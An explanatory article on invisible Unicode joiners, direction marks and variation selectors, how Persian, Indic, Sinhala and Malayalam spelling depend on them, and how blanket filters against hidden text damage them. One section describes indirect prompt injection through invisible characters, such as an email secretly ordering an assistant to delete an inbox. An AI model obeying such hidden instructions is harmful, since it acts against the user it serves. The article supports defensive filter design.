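# Legitimate uses of zero-width joiners, direction marks and variation selectors, and how filters can spare them

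## What these invisible characters are and why defences delete them

In Persian, نامه‌ای means "a letter" (the kind sent by mail) and نامهای means "names". In a computer file, the two words differ only by an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ), after the fourth letter of the first word, so software that deletes it changes "a letter" into "names".

ZWNJ is part of Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses to store text. A few hundred Unicode characters are invisible but change how the text around them looks or reads. Persian needs ZWNJ for ordinary spelling, and Malayalam, Sinhala, Arabic, Hebrew, some Japanese names and many emoji rely on it or on similar characters. Attackers also use runs of invisible characters to carry instructions that a person does not see but a language model reads. Many developers therefore delete the characters from all text before it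 reaches a model, which blocks the hidden instructions but also damages Persian text.

### Code points and shapes

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode gives each character one number, its code point, which people write in base sixteen after the prefix "U+". Capital A is U+0041, and ZWNJ is U+200C. Unicode now has 172,808 characters, according to *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026) by the Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the standard.

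A code point does not fix a character's shape. Fonts supply the shapes, called glyphs, and rendering software chooses among them each time it draws the text. The Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* gives the example of a lower-case "a", which is U+0061 with or without a hook on top. Arabic letters vary more because the script is cursive. A letter has one form when it connects to both neighbours and another when it stands alone, but its code point stays the same. A single glyph can also represent two code points, as in the many fonts that draw "f" and "i" together as a ligature.

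Invisible characters take effect at this drawing stage. When a ZWNJ sits between two Arabic letters that would normally connect, rendering software uses the letters' unconnected forms and draws nothing for the ZWNJ itself. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the chapter of the standard that covers most of these characters, treats ZWNJ and its opposite, the zero-width joiner (ZWJ), as requests. Rendering software should take them into account but may disregard them.

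The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* say that software should draw nothing for an invisible character, such as ZWJ, that it does not support at all. ZWJ has no appearance of its own even where software supports it fully, so showing a box would add clutter and no information. However, a computer with no font for the letter *ka* of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, should show a box or some other stand-in, because otherwise the reader would think that the text had no letter there.

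Characters of this second kind are labelled Default_Ignorable_Code_Point in Unicode's data files and are usually called default-ignorable characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* lists the two joiners, the controls for text direction, the variation selectors, the soft hyphen, the zero-width space, some invisible mathematical operators and a few fillers for Korean. The list excludes ordinary spaces because they take up room on the line. It also excludes control codes and private-use characters (code points whose meaning is set by private agreement). For security reasons, the Unicode Consortium wants software that cannot interpret those to show a visible stand-in.

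The label "ignorable" governs how software displays a character it doesn't support, but it doesn't permit software to delete the character from the text. According to Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, the label is meant to let some programs use these characters where the standard gives them a function, while all other programs can fall back without showing anything. This invisible fallback also makes the characters useful for hiding information.

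The table lists the characters that matter most here.

| Character | Code points | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) | U+200C | Keeps two neighbouring characters from joining |
| Zero-width joiner (ZWJ) | U+200D | Joins neighbouring characters, or gives a letter its connecting form |
| Left-to-right mark (LRM) | U+200E | Acts like an invisible left-to-right letter |
| Right-to-left mark (RLM) | U+200F | Acts like an invisible right-to-left letter |
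| Arabic letter mark (ALM) | U+061C | Acts like an invisible Arabic letter |
| Stateful direction controls: embeddings, overrides, isolates and the characters that close them | U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Set the direction of a whole stretch of text |
| Variation selectors 1–16 | U+FE00–U+FE0F | Pick a listed form of the character before, such as its emoji or its plain-text style |
| Variation selectors 17–256 | U+E0100–U+E01EF | Pick a registered form of the Chinese character before |
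| Tag characters | U+E0000–U+E007F | Spell the region code inside a few flag emoji, such as Scotland's |

Each of the three direction marks works alone, at the point where it is placed. The nine stateful controls normally come in pairs, an opener and a closer, and an opener's effect lasts until its closer or the end of the paragraph. Cutting or pasting can separate a pair, so these controls are more fragile than the marks, and a poorly designed filter has more ways to disrupt how a line displays.

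A variation selector changes how the preceding character is displayed only if the Unicode Consortium has listed that combination of character and selector in its standard data, its emoji data or its registry of ideograph variants.

All of these characters are part of the text, unlike bold type or font settings, which an application applies separately. They usually survive when someone copies a sentence into a plain-text field, so a Persian writer can rely on a ZWNJ reaching the recipient of a chat message, but hidden instructions survive in the same way.

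### How invisible text reaches a model

A language model receives the user's request and any documents it has to work on as a single stretch of text, with no reliable separation between instructions to follow and material to read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in a page, file or message so that an AI system that later reads it will follow them.

*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post on the Amazon Web Services security blog, describes a scenario in which an assistant inside an email program summarises incoming mail. Jeff receives what looks like an ordinary, rather long letter, but between two visible lines it contains an order, written in invisible characters, to delete the whole inbox. When he asks for a summary, the assistant reads the order along with the rest of the letter and may carry it out.

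Many attackers write the same order in plain words, but Jeff might read those. If the order is in invisible characters, the screen shows none of it, but the program that hands the message to the model passes on every code point unless something removes them first. The same is true of a web page that an AI agent fetches, a shared document, or a passage that a user copies from a compromised site and pastes into a chat.

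*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. It found that they could follow instructions written in invisible characters, mostly when they had a tool for running code and a prompt that explained how to read the hidden text.

Security people worried about invisible characters before they worried about language models. In *Unicode Identifiers and Syntax*, the part of the standard that covers names in programs and similar systems, Davis and Leroy (2025) point out that someone can use these characters to make two different strings look the same and pass off one name as another. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which publishes material from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes their use to conceal malicious payloads, including prompt injections in emails and documents. Language models added to the problem because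 they can process the hidden part as language.

One response is to make the hidden text visible. In version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium added recommendations for showing variation selectors that appear where the standard does not sanction them, and gave attacks on AI applications as one reason. In March 2026, Freytag and colleagues proposed covering more characters. Under their proposal, software would show the box for a missing glyph wherever a default-ignorable character cannot have a sensible meaning, such as a variation selector straight after a line break.

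A row of boxes on the screen would warn Jeff, but it does much less for an agent that reads two hundred web pages unattended, because the model doesn't take its input from the screen. Developers of such systems want the characters removed before the text reaches the model.

### Blanket stripping

The most common way to remove these characters is blanket stripping, which deletes every character on a fixed list regardless of context. It takes a few lines of code, requires no knowledge of any human language, and gives the same result every time. The developer also does not have to guess how an attacker has encoded a message, because a correct implementation removes every character on the list.

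What a filter breaks depends on which characters it removes. The AWS sample code removes only the tag characters, and AWS acknowledges that some flag emoji will then reach the model as plain black flags. Longer removal lists also include the joiners. Graves recommends filtering as a defence but warns against stripping every zero-width character, because Indian scripts and many emoji need them.

Unlike blanket stripping, Unicode normalization leaves most of these invisible characters in place. It converts equivalent encodings of the same text to a single standard form, so that an "é" stored as one code point matches one stored as "e" plus an accent.

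Deleting these characters also differs from ignoring them during a comparison, and a developer could easily mistake the standard's advice on ignoring them for advice to delete them. The Unicode Consortium recommends that search functions and spell-checkers filter out the joiners when matching text, but warns against doing so blindly, above all in Indic scripts, where a joiner can be part of the spelling. Software that compares identifiers often goes further and applies a standard conversion that drops every default-ignorable character from the strings it compares. Both methods can leave the document itself unchanged. A filter in front of a model alters the text the model works on, and if the model then quotes, edits or files that text, the alteration reaches people too. The consortium explicitly advises that a program that modifies text must keep direction controls correctly matched, or it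 will disrupt the layout.

### Which characters have a job

Some invisible characters do so little in ordinary writing that a filter can remove them almost harmlessly. The byte order mark, U+FEFF, is the usual example. At the very start of a file, it is a signature that software can use to identify the file's encoding and byte order. In the middle of a text, it is usually left over from someone carelessly joining two files.

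Even so, the mark can still have a meaning there, because until Unicode 3.2 U+FEFF was also the only character that forbade a line break without adding a space. Software should still honour that meaning in old texts, but new texts should use U+2060, the word joiner, instead. Deleting a stray U+FEFF can therefore cause at most an unwanted line break.

Filters have even less reason to spare the six characters from U+206A to U+206F. These characters once switched features such as the shape of digits on and off, and the Unicode Consortium now strongly discourages their use.

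Other cases are less clear. A soft hyphen marks where a long word may divide at the end of a line, and the word reads the same without it. The combining grapheme joiner, U+034F, joins nothing despite its name, and most people will never type it. But scholars of Hebrew texts sometimes need two vowel points under one letter in a particular order, and normalization can reorder them unless this character stands between them. If a filter removes it, the text looks intact until a later program normalizes it and the order is lost.

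Many lists of suspicious characters include the zero-width space, U+200B, but it has an everyday use in much of Southeast Asia. Thai, Khmer and Burmese are written without visible spaces between words, so programs need another way to find word boundaries when breaking a line or selecting a word on a double-click. A writer or an editing program can mark those boundaries with zero-width spaces. The Unicode Consortium also lists Japanese as a language where the character can be used. It normally takes up no room, although software that spreads letters out to fill a line may add space there, as it does between other letters.

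Deleting a zero-width space does less damage than in the Persian example, because the letters and their order don't change. But it removes the writer's record of where one word ends and the next begins. Software can often recover these boundaries with a dictionary, but it is less reliable with names and rare words, and a mistake may make a line break inside a word. In English, the zero-width space does little beyond letting a long web address run over two lines.

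Despite their similar names, the zero-width space and the joiners are not interchangeable. The zero-width space doesn't affect whether letters connect, and ZWNJ and ZWJ don't affect where words or lines break. A filter that converted all three to one of them would still spoil the text.

A filter cannot judge a joiner or variation selector by the character alone, because its effect depends on the characters around it. A ZWJ between two Latin x's changes nothing, because the letters neither connect nor form a ligature. The second of two ZWJs in a row should have no effect anywhere. A variation selector also has no effect after a character if the combination is not listed. The same code points do change what the reader sees when they are next to an Arabic letter, a Devanagari consonant or the right emoji.

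## The zero-width non-joiner in Persian and other Arabic-script languages

Persian uses the Arabic alphabet with a few added letters. Most letters connect to their neighbours, in print as well as in handwriting. Persian builds many words by attaching prefixes and endings, and its spelling often requires the last letter of one part to stay unconnected from the first letter of the next. On a computer, a ZWNJ placed between the two letters stops them from connecting.

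### How Arabic letters connect

Most Arabic letters have four shapes, according to *Arabic & Persian Layout Requirements* (2025), a draft note from W3C, the organisation that sets web standards. A letter has its isolated shape when it connects to no other letter, its initial shape when it connects only to the next letter, its final shape when it connects only to the previous one, and its medial shape when it connects to both.

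Rendering software picks each letter's shape using the joining type, a property that Unicode assigns to every character. "Right" and "left" in the names of the types refer to positions on the screen. Because Arabic runs from right to left, "right" means the letter before and "left" means the letter after.

| Joining type | Connects to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-joining | The letters before and after | beh, meem, noon, heh |
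| Right-joining | Only the letter before | alef, dal, reh, vav |
| Left-joining | Only the letter after | None in Arabic, a few in rarer scripts such as Manichaean |
| Join-causing | Both sides, without changing its own shape | ZWJ; tatweel, a visible connecting stroke |
| Non-joining | Nothing | ZWNJ, spaces, digits, Latin letters |
| Transparent | Software skips it | Vowel marks, most other invisible characters |

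To draw a letter, the software finds the nearest character on each side, skipping any transparent ones. Two neighbours connect only if the first can connect forward and the second can connect backward. A beh therefore connects to an alef that follows it, but alef never connects forward, so a beh after an alef takes its initial or isolated shape. This is why many Arabic and Persian words have small gaps inside them although they contain no spaces.

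ZWNJ works within the same procedure. The Unicode Consortium explains that a joiner usually changes a letter's neighbour, not how its shape is selected. The letters on either side of a ZWNJ take the shapes they would have if a space separated them, but ZWNJ takes up no room and does not divide the word. The Iranian national standard for character sets uses the name "pseudo space" for it, and Persian writers usually call it the half-space.

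A right-to-left mark in the same position would not have this effect, because it is transparent to joining and the letters on either side would still connect.

### "A letter" and "names of"

The pair نامهای ("names") and نامه‌ای ("a letter") comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025). The table shows both words in reading order.

| Character | Code point | Joining type | Shape in "names" | Shape in "a letter" |
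|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | U+0646 | Dual | Initial | Initial |
| alef | U+0627 | Right | Final | Final |
| meem | U+0645 | Dual | Initial | Initial |
| heh | U+0647 | Dual | Medial | Final |
| ZWNJ | U+200C | Non-joining | Absent | Invisible |
| alef | U+0627 | Right | Final | Isolated |
| Farsi yeh | U+06CC | Dual | Isolated | Isolated |

Only the heh and the second alef differ in shape, but they show the reader where to divide the word. The first word, more exactly "names of", consists of *nām* ("name"), the plural ending *-hā*, and a last letter that represents *-ye*, a linking sound that Persian puts between a noun and the word that describes or owns it. The second word consists of *nāme* ("letter"), whose final heh stands for the vowel *e*, and the ending *-i* ("a").

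The plural ending normally needs a ZWNJ too, according to the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the Arabic script, so a careful writer would type "names of" as نام‌های, with a ZWNJ after the meem. The two words then have the same six letters and differ only in the position of the ZWNJ. If a filter deletes it, they become the same string, and the reader has to guess from the rest of the sentence which word was meant.

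This pattern is regular in Persian and can arise whenever one noun looks like another noun plus a final heh. A contributor to WordPress's development site found that removing the ZWNJ from a web address turned "word" (*kalame-i*, with the hyphen marking the ZWNJ) into "cabbages". Esfahbod (2016) lists several more examples, including *khāne-i*, "a house", which reads as "khans of" without its ZWNJ.

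### Where Persian spelling uses ZWNJ

Many everyday verbs, such as می‌توانم (*mi-tavānam*, "I can") and می‌بینم (*mi-binam*, "I see"), begin with the prefix *mi-*. *PerSpaCor* (Ebrahimkhani and Ansari, 2025), a study of software that corrects Persian spacing, gives the rule that a ZWNJ must separate this prefix from the verb. A ZWNJ also separates the plural ending *-hā* from its noun, as in گرگ‌ها (*gorg-hā*, "wolves").

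ZWNJ matters most after a final heh. Persian seldom writes short vowels, but it does write a final *e*, using heh. In the middle of a connected group, readers take heh for the consonant *h*. Deleting the ZWNJ between *khāne* ("house") and its plural ending connects the heh to the ending and produces خانهها, which Esfahbod gives as an example of an illegible result. The indefinite ending in "a letter" needs a ZWNJ for the same reason.

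Many compounds also contain a ZWNJ, such as تکیه‌گاه (*takye-gāh*, "support"), but usage varies more here. *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* (Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi, 2020) gives *pul-dār* ("rich") and *doruq-gu* ("liar") as examples where writers follow different styles. According to the paper, the general principle is to put a ZWNJ between the parts of a compound, and between a word and its prefixes or endings, to stop letters from connecting across the boundary.

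The Academy of Persian Language and Literature, which regulates the language in Iran, sets the official rules. It updated its rules on ZWNJ in 2015 and published a new edition, *دستور خطّ فارسي* ("Persian Orthography"), in 2022. Nasseh and Akhlaqi (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of the New and Previous Orthography* that spelling has some legal weight in Iran, since Article 15 of the constitution requires official documents, correspondence and textbooks to be in Persian script. But according to Doostmohammadi and colleagues, only a few people follow the Academy's rules on spaces and ZWNJ, even in formal writing.

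Part of the trouble may be that the half-space is fairly new. An article in the Academy's journal, *نگاهی به نیم‌فاصله از دریچهٔ دستور زبان و نگارش* ("A look at the half-space through grammar and writing"), finds that Persian style guides seldom mention it by name. The guides tell people to write two parts "separately" or with "no space", and neither phrase clearly distinguishes a half-space from the alternatives.

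Other languages written in Arabic script also need ZWNJ. W3C lists Urdu with Persian as a language where some words, mostly compounds, contain letters that must not connect where they otherwise would. The Unicode Consortium also cites the vowels of Ottoman Turkish. Arabic itself rarely needs the character, so a developer who tests a filter only on Arabic text would probably see no damage.

### Deleting ZWNJ or replacing it with a space

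Some filters replace the invisible character with an ordinary space. The word بهره‌وری (*bahre-vari*, "efficiency") shows how this differs from deleting the character. Sarabadani used the word as an example in a W3C discussion about whether removing joiners can change a text's meaning.

| Text | What a reader sees | Word boundaries | Search for the correct spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| بهره‌وری, with ZWNJ | "Efficiency" | One word | Matches |
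| بهرهوری, ZWNJ deleted | Nonsense, because the heh connects to the vav | One word | Matches only if the software ignores ZWNJ |
| بهره وری, with a space | "Efficiency" in a discouraged spelling | Two words, and a line can break between them | Does not match, even if the software ignores ZWNJ |

According to Sarabadani, people whose keyboards lack a ZWNJ key already type a space instead, and native speakers understand it. r12a's *Persian (draft)* (2022), a description of the writing system, is stricter. It says that some writers put a space before an ending or connect it, but that neither option is available after a final heh. Both sources agree that connecting the letters there is wrong and differ only on the space, which Sarabadani's evidence suggests readers tolerate.

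Even deleting the ZWNJ after *mi-* does little harm to the meaning. In *ZWNJ in Persian*, a GitHub discussion among programmers, one user lists three spellings of *mi-konad* ("he or she does") that readers may see: with a ZWNJ, with a space, and with the letters connected. The user prefers the ZWNJ because it is easy to read and keeps the word together, but finds all three tolerable.

Replacing the ZWNJ with a space can also change the grammar. Doostmohammadi and colleagues give the example of *xaridāri-šode*, which is an adjective ("bought") with a ZWNJ and a verb with a space. For human readers, a space is still usually less harmful than deletion, which changes the letter shapes. But software that counts, indexes or compares words will treat the one word as two.

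Software can restore many of the missing characters. Doostmohammadi and colleagues removed every space and ZWNJ from Persian text and trained the language model BERT to put them back. They scored it with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and misplaced characters. For ZWNJ, the model scored 0.93 on a large, tidy collection of texts and 0.80 on 500 difficult sentences from Twitter, news sites and forums. Restoration would be easier after a filter that deletes only ZWNJ, because the spaces would still be there. Even so, the program would be guessing, and it could distinguish a pair such as "a letter" and "names of" only from the surrounding sentence.

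WordPress users faced a milder version of this choice. In *Do not use ZWNJ and ZWJ in post name (slug and url)*, behzadian complained that a ZWNJ in a post's title appears in the web address as %e2%80%8c. behzadian proposed replacing the character when WordPress builds the address, but acknowledged that پیامک‌ها ("text messages") is misspelled without its ZWNJ. An address containing the code still leads to the right page, whereas replacing the ZWNJ may leave a different word in the address, such as the word for cabbages.

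### ZWNJ after letters that never connect forward

Alef, dal, reh and vav never connect to the letter after them, so a ZWNJ typed after one of them changes no shapes. Some writers type it anyway to mark the boundary between two parts of a word. RIFR's *نکته‌های نگارشی* (2020) ("Notes on writing"), guidance from an Iranian research institute, describes the half-space as a gap inside a word, usually between the parts of a compound and often after a letter that does not connect. Its examples include *āzād-mard* ("free man"), where the first part ends in dal, and *por-darāmad* ("high-income"), where it ends in reh.

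Deleting a ZWNJ from these words doesn't change the shape of any letter, but it removes the writer's marking of where the parts of the word meet, and the word no longer matches an exact search for the original spelling. A filter that permits ZWNJ only where it breaks a cursive connection would delete it here, and a person comparing the two versions on screen would be unlikely to notice.

A letter's joining type shows where a ZWNJ can matter, but whether a reader sees the effect also depends on the font. In 2008 Alireza Saleh, of Iran's domain-name registry, reported that a ZWNJ after the letters tah and zah usually made no visible difference, although both letters are dual-joining. Roozbeh Pournader, a native Persian speaker and Unicode specialist, replied in *ZWNJ and CONTEXT* (2008) that the font was the cause. Designers who had only Arabic in mind sometimes reused one glyph for several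 forms of a letter, while a good Persian font would show the difference. He suggested that anyone who wanted to be extra secure would have to test every pair of letters in every font that users were likely to have.

### ZWJ in abbreviations and lists

ZWJ can give a letter its connecting shape even when it has no visible letter to connect to. Persian and Arabic abbreviations of the Hijri calendar's name use the initial form of heh, the shape that joins to a following letter. The abbreviation for a year in Iran's solar Hijri calendar is ه‍.ش., with a ZWJ between the heh and the full stop. Without the ZWJ, the heh takes its isolated shape, which looks very much like ٥, the digit five in the numerals that Egypt and Iraq use.

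Lists lettered with the Arabic alphabet have the same problem. r12a notes that the fifth label in the traditional order is a heh followed by a ZWJ, which distinguishes it from the Arabic digit five. Some writers use a tatweel to force the connecting shape, but W3C recommends ZWJ because a tatweel adds a visible stroke that widens the letter.

An abbreviation may also need a letter in its initial shape right before another letter that it must not touch. The writer then types a ZWJ, which produces the initial shape, followed by a ZWNJ, which stops the next letter from joining. A filter that treats any two consecutive invisible characters as suspicious would break this legitimate pair.

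ZWJ is much less important to Persian than ZWNJ. ebraminio (2016), another participant in the W3C discussion, describes it as rare in ordinary and formal text and thinks removing it might do little harm. That seems fair for running prose, but less so for dates and lists. W3C advises preserving both characters when storing and displaying text, because they are part of the correct spelling.

### How often ZWNJ occurs

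Ebrahimkhani and Ansari counted characters in two standard collections of Persian text, Bijankhan and Peykare, which together contain more than 12 million words. ZWNJ made up 1.4% of the characters in Bijankhan and 1.5% in Peykare. Each collection had about two ZWNJs per sentence, or roughly one for every fifteen words. At that rate, a blanket filter would delete about 200 ZWNJs from a 3,000-word article.

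These figures come from corrected text, in which Ebrahimkhani and Ansari had repaired missing ZWNJs and adjusted the older material to the 2015 rules. Ordinary writing is much less consistent. Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared their 500 difficult sentences, as originally typed, with corrected versions. The original spaces scored an F1 of 0.93, but the original ZWNJs scored only 0.57. The researchers had chosen sentences with errors, so typical Persian text presumably has fewer.

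People leave the character out partly because it is invisible and they don't notice when it is missing. It is also awkward to type. Microsoft's Persian keyboard for Windows requires Ctrl+Shift+2, according to a bug report for the office software LibreOffice. On many phones the ZWNJ key is next to the space bar, and people hit the wrong one. Ebrahimkhani and Ansari add that language models learn these mistakes from the web and repeat them in the Persian they write.

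A filter that deletes ZWNJs damages Persian text more than writers who omit them do. A writer who leaves one out can choose a spelling that still works, and after a final heh often types a space instead. The filter connects the letters even in words where that produces nonsense.

### Pournader's objection

In 2005, version 4.0 of the Unicode Standard advised that text-analysis software, such as spell-checkers and find-and-replace functions, should ignore both joiners. Pournader objected that this was incorrect for every language he knew that used the Arabic script and either joiner, because omitting or misplacing a joiner is often a spelling error. Sasaki (2005), in *ZWNJ and ZWJ being ignorable*, forwarded the objection to two W3C mailing lists because it might affect the standard for web addresses in non-Latin scripts. Duerst (2005), in a message with the same title, answered that Unicode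 should correct its own text and that the web standard needed no change, because it compares nearly all of an address code point by code point.

Unicode's current advice on searching and spell-checking is milder, but its warning about blind filtering mentions Indic scripts and not Persian. The Unicode Consortium's chapter on the Arabic script warns that ignoring or removing non-joiners in languages such as Persian will change a text's meaning or make it meaningless. Someone who reads only the search advice could easily conclude that Persian is safe to filter.

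Pournader is clearly right about spell-checkers, since a program that discards every ZWNJ cannot report a missing one. The objection is weaker for search, because people often omit the character, and a search that ignores it will find *mi-konad* either way. Such a search will occasionally return false matches. As ebraminio points out, *tan-hā* ("bodies") and *tanhā* ("lonely") differ only by a ZWNJ, so a search for either would return both. False matches are more harmful in find-and-replace, where a command to replace every "lonely" would also overwrite "bodies".

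## Joiners in the scripts of South Asia

In most scripts of India and Sri Lanka, a joiner affects how two consonants combine when there is no vowel between them, whereas in Persian it affects whether neighbouring letters connect. The result varies by script and can depend on whether the joiner comes before or after the virama, the sign that removes a consonant's vowel.

### Consonants, viramas and conjuncts

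Hindi, Marathi and Nepali use the Devanagari script, in which each consonant letter has a built-in vowel, usually a short *a*. The letter क (U+0915) therefore stands for *ka*. A vowel sign replaces the built-in vowel, so कि is *ki*. To write *k* with no vowel, a writer adds the virama (U+094D), a small stroke under the letter, which gives क्.

When another consonant follows the virama, the two consonants usually merge into a conjunct and the virama disappears. In some conjuncts both letters are easy to recognise, but in क्ष (*kṣa*), which combines ka and ssa, neither is. According to the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the scripts of India, a well-designed font may contain hundreds of conjunct shapes. These shapes have no code points of their own, so rendering software uses the sequence of letters to select the right one.

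A writer who does not want the full conjunct can put a joiner after the virama.

| Characters | Code points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ka, virama, ssa | U+0915 U+094D U+0937 | क्ष, the full conjunct |
| ka, virama, ZWNJ, ssa | U+0915 U+094D U+200C U+0937 | क्‌ष, ka with a visible virama, then ssa |
| ka, virama, ZWJ, ssa | U+0915 U+094D U+200D U+0937 | क्‍ष, a half form of ka, then ssa |

In Devanagari, the letters *ka* and *ṣa* with a virama between them usually merge into the single shape क्ष. Adding a zero-width joiner after the virama puts *ka* in its half form instead, and adding a zero-width non-joiner keeps *ka* whole with a visible virama. A half form is a consonant without part of its right-hand side, which shows that it has no vowel and belongs with the next letter. Readers pronounce all three versions *kṣa*. If a filter deletes either character, the second and third versions become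 the first.

Deleting a ZWNJ can also move a vowel. The sign for *i* follows its consonant in the file but appears to the left of it on the screen. In त्रि (*tri*), the sign appears to the left of the whole conjunct. With a ZWNJ after the virama, the sign appears between the two consonants, so a filter that removes the ZWNJ joins the consonants and moves the vowel to the left of both.

ISCII, the Indian national standard on which Unicode based its codes for these scripts, already offered these choices, using ordinary signs. The Unicode Consortium's *Indic Scripts and Languages* explains that in ISCII a doubled virama stayed visible, and a virama followed by a nukta (normally a dot under a letter) produced the half form. Unicode replaced the second virama with ZWNJ and the nukta with ZWJ, so filters that delete invisible characters can erase the distinction.

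The font also affects what a reader sees. If the font lacks a conjunct, software should use a half form, and if it lacks that too, a visible virama. The three sequences in the table may therefore look the same in a limited font, and a developer who tests a filter with that font would not see that the filter had removed a joiner.

### "Eyewitness" and "Sri Lanka"

In its security standard, the Unicode Consortium gives a Malayalam word that needs ZWNJ and a Sinhala name that needs ZWJ.

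| Meaning | Characters around the joiner | With the joiner | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eyewitness" (Malayalam) | ka U+0D15, virama U+0D4D, ZWNJ, sa U+0D38 | ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി | ദൃക്സാക്ഷി |
| "Sri Lanka" (Sinhala) | sha U+0DC1, virama U+0DCA, ZWJ, ra U+0DBB | ශ්‍රී ලංකා | ශ්රී ලංකා |

The Malayalam word *dṛksākṣi* combines *dṛk* ("sight") and *sākṣi* ("witness"). The ZWNJ between the two parts keeps the *k* from forming a conjunct with the *s*. Without it, the spelling is incorrect. The word contains another ka with a virama, in *kṣi*, but the conjunct is correct there, so the writer types no joiner. Rendering software therefore needs the ZWNJ to determine which of the two viramas to show.

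Sinhala uses ZWJ to form conjuncts, whereas in Devanagari it prevents a full conjunct. Without ZWJ, two Sinhala consonants with a virama between them normally stay separate, and the virama is visible. With it, the ra in *śrī*, the first word of Sri Lanka's name, becomes a curved stroke beneath the sha. According to Microsoft's documentation for font developers, this shape is called rakaaraansaya and forms a ligature with most consonants before it.

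According to the Unicode Consortium, removing the space between *śrī* and *laṃkā* leaves the name legible, but removing the ZWJ changes the first cluster completely and gives an unacceptable result.

Kaplan (2007) discussed the same cluster in *The subtle difference between ශ්රී ලංකාව and ශ්‍රීලංකාව*, after a reader asked about the country's name on a map of South Asia. Kaplan warned that the two spellings might look alike on a computer without up-to-date rendering software. On such a computer, a reader would not have seen the effect of deleting the ZWJ.

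### Marathi, Bengali and Kannada ra

Ra, the letter for *r*, changes shape a great deal in these scripts. When it comes first in a Devanagari cluster, it normally becomes a small hook, called a repha, above the next consonant. Marathi, Bengali and Kannada writers can use ZWJ to get a different form.

| Language | Characters | With ZWJ | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | ra U+0930, virama U+094D, ZWJ, ya U+092F | दर्‍या, "valleys" | दर्या, "ocean" |
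| Bengali | ra U+09B0, ZWJ, virama U+09CD, ya U+09AF | র‍্যাশ, "rash" | র্যাশ, with a repha over the ya |
| Kannada | ra U+0CB0, ZWJ, virama U+0CCD, ka U+0C95 | ರ‍್ಕ, *rka* with a full ra | ರ್ಕ, *rka* with a reduced ra |

The Marathi pair comes from *Joiners (ZWJ/ZWNJ) with Semantic content for words in Indian subcontinent languages* (Ganesan 2007), a submission to the Unicode Consortium. In "valleys", the ra has a short curved form called eyelash ra, while "ocean" has the repha. A second pair is आचार्‍यास ("to the cook") and आचार्यास ("to the teacher"). Deleting the ZWJ turns the first word of each pair into the second, and readers can then tell which one the writer meant only from the rest of the sentence.

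Unicode also allows eyelash ra to be written without a joiner, as the letter rra (U+0931) followed by a virama. A filter that removes joiners leaves "valleys" intact when it is spelled this way. *Allowing Special Characters in Identifiers* (2007), a Unicode Consortium proposal for public review, listed the ZWJ spelling as superseded. Ganesan disagreed, arguing that these Marathi and Nepali words contain an ordinary ra and that rra serves to transliterate Dravidian languages such as Tamil. The consortium's current rendering rules support both spellings, keeping the one with ZWJ for compatibility with version 2.0 of the standard. Whether a filter damages a Marathi word can therefore depend on which sequence the writer's keyboard produced.

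In Bengali, ZWJ distinguishes two readings of the sequence ra, virama, ya. A ra at the start of a cluster normally becomes a repha, and a ya at the end takes a form called ya-phalaa, so the sequence could mean either a repha on a full ya or a full ra with ya-phalaa. The standard gives the plain sequence the first meaning and requires a ZWJ straight after the ra for the second. Bengali needs the second for loanwords such as "rash", because ya-phalaa and the sign for long *a* together spell the vowel in the English word "bat". The same word without ya-phalaa, রাশ, means "a whole lot". A filter that deletes the ZWJ changes the ra with ya-phalaa into a repha on a full ya, which the writer did not intend.

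Kannada readers pronounce both forms in the table *rka*. By default, the reduced ra appears after the ka, even though readers pronounce it first. With a ZWJ, the full ra comes first and the ka is reduced.

In the Bengali and Kannada examples, the ZWJ comes before the virama, but in Marathi it comes after. A filter that spares joiners only after a virama would protect the Marathi words and damage the Bengali one. Devanagari can also need ZWJ before the virama because, according to the Unicode Consortium, languages such as Braj Bhasha, a relative of Hindi, distinguish grammatically between a ya with a repha above it and a full ra with a reduced ya.

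### Malayalam's chillu letters

Malayalam has special letters, called chillus, for consonants without a vowel. Five of them are common, and none starts a word. Unicode added single code points for chillus in version 5.1, released in 2008. Before that, writers produced each one with an ordinary consonant, a virama and a ZWJ.

| Chillu | Single code point | Older sequence |
|---|---|---|
| ൺ (*nn*) | U+0D7A | U+0D23 U+0D4D U+200D |
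| ൻ (*n*) | U+0D7B | U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D |
| ർ (*rr*) | U+0D7C | U+0D30 U+0D4D U+200D |
| ൽ (*l*) | U+0D7D | U+0D32 U+0D4D U+200D |
| ൾ (*ll*) | U+0D7E | U+0D33 U+0D4D U+200D |

The change followed a long argument about whether an invisible character could distinguish two words. Ganesan reproduces a 2005 message in which Ken Whistler, a Unicode specialist, says the discussion kept returning to the advice in Unicode 4.0 that text-analysis software should ignore joiners. Pournader had objected to the same advice as it applied to Persian. Software that ignored ZWJ could confuse a chillu with an ordinary consonant and virama. In *Critical review of Rachana (L2/05-210) and arguments for encoding Malayalam Chillu*, Cibu C. J. (2005) argued for separate code points, partly because a chillu followed by a consonant is not equivalent to two consonants with a virama between them.

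Whistler answered that the change might make Malayalam text more ambiguous, because the old sequences would still exist alongside the new letters. Ganesan proposed making each new letter formally equivalent to its old sequence, which would have let Unicode normalization convert one into the other. The consortium added the letters without that equivalence, so normalization leaves both spellings unchanged.

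In *Correction to L2/07-090, L2/07-129*, a document about encoding Malayalam, Johny (2007) said that writers should stop using the old sequences for chillus. For existing text, Johny said that rendering software should still display these sequences correctly and that programs should avoid stripping the ZWJ from them as far as possible.

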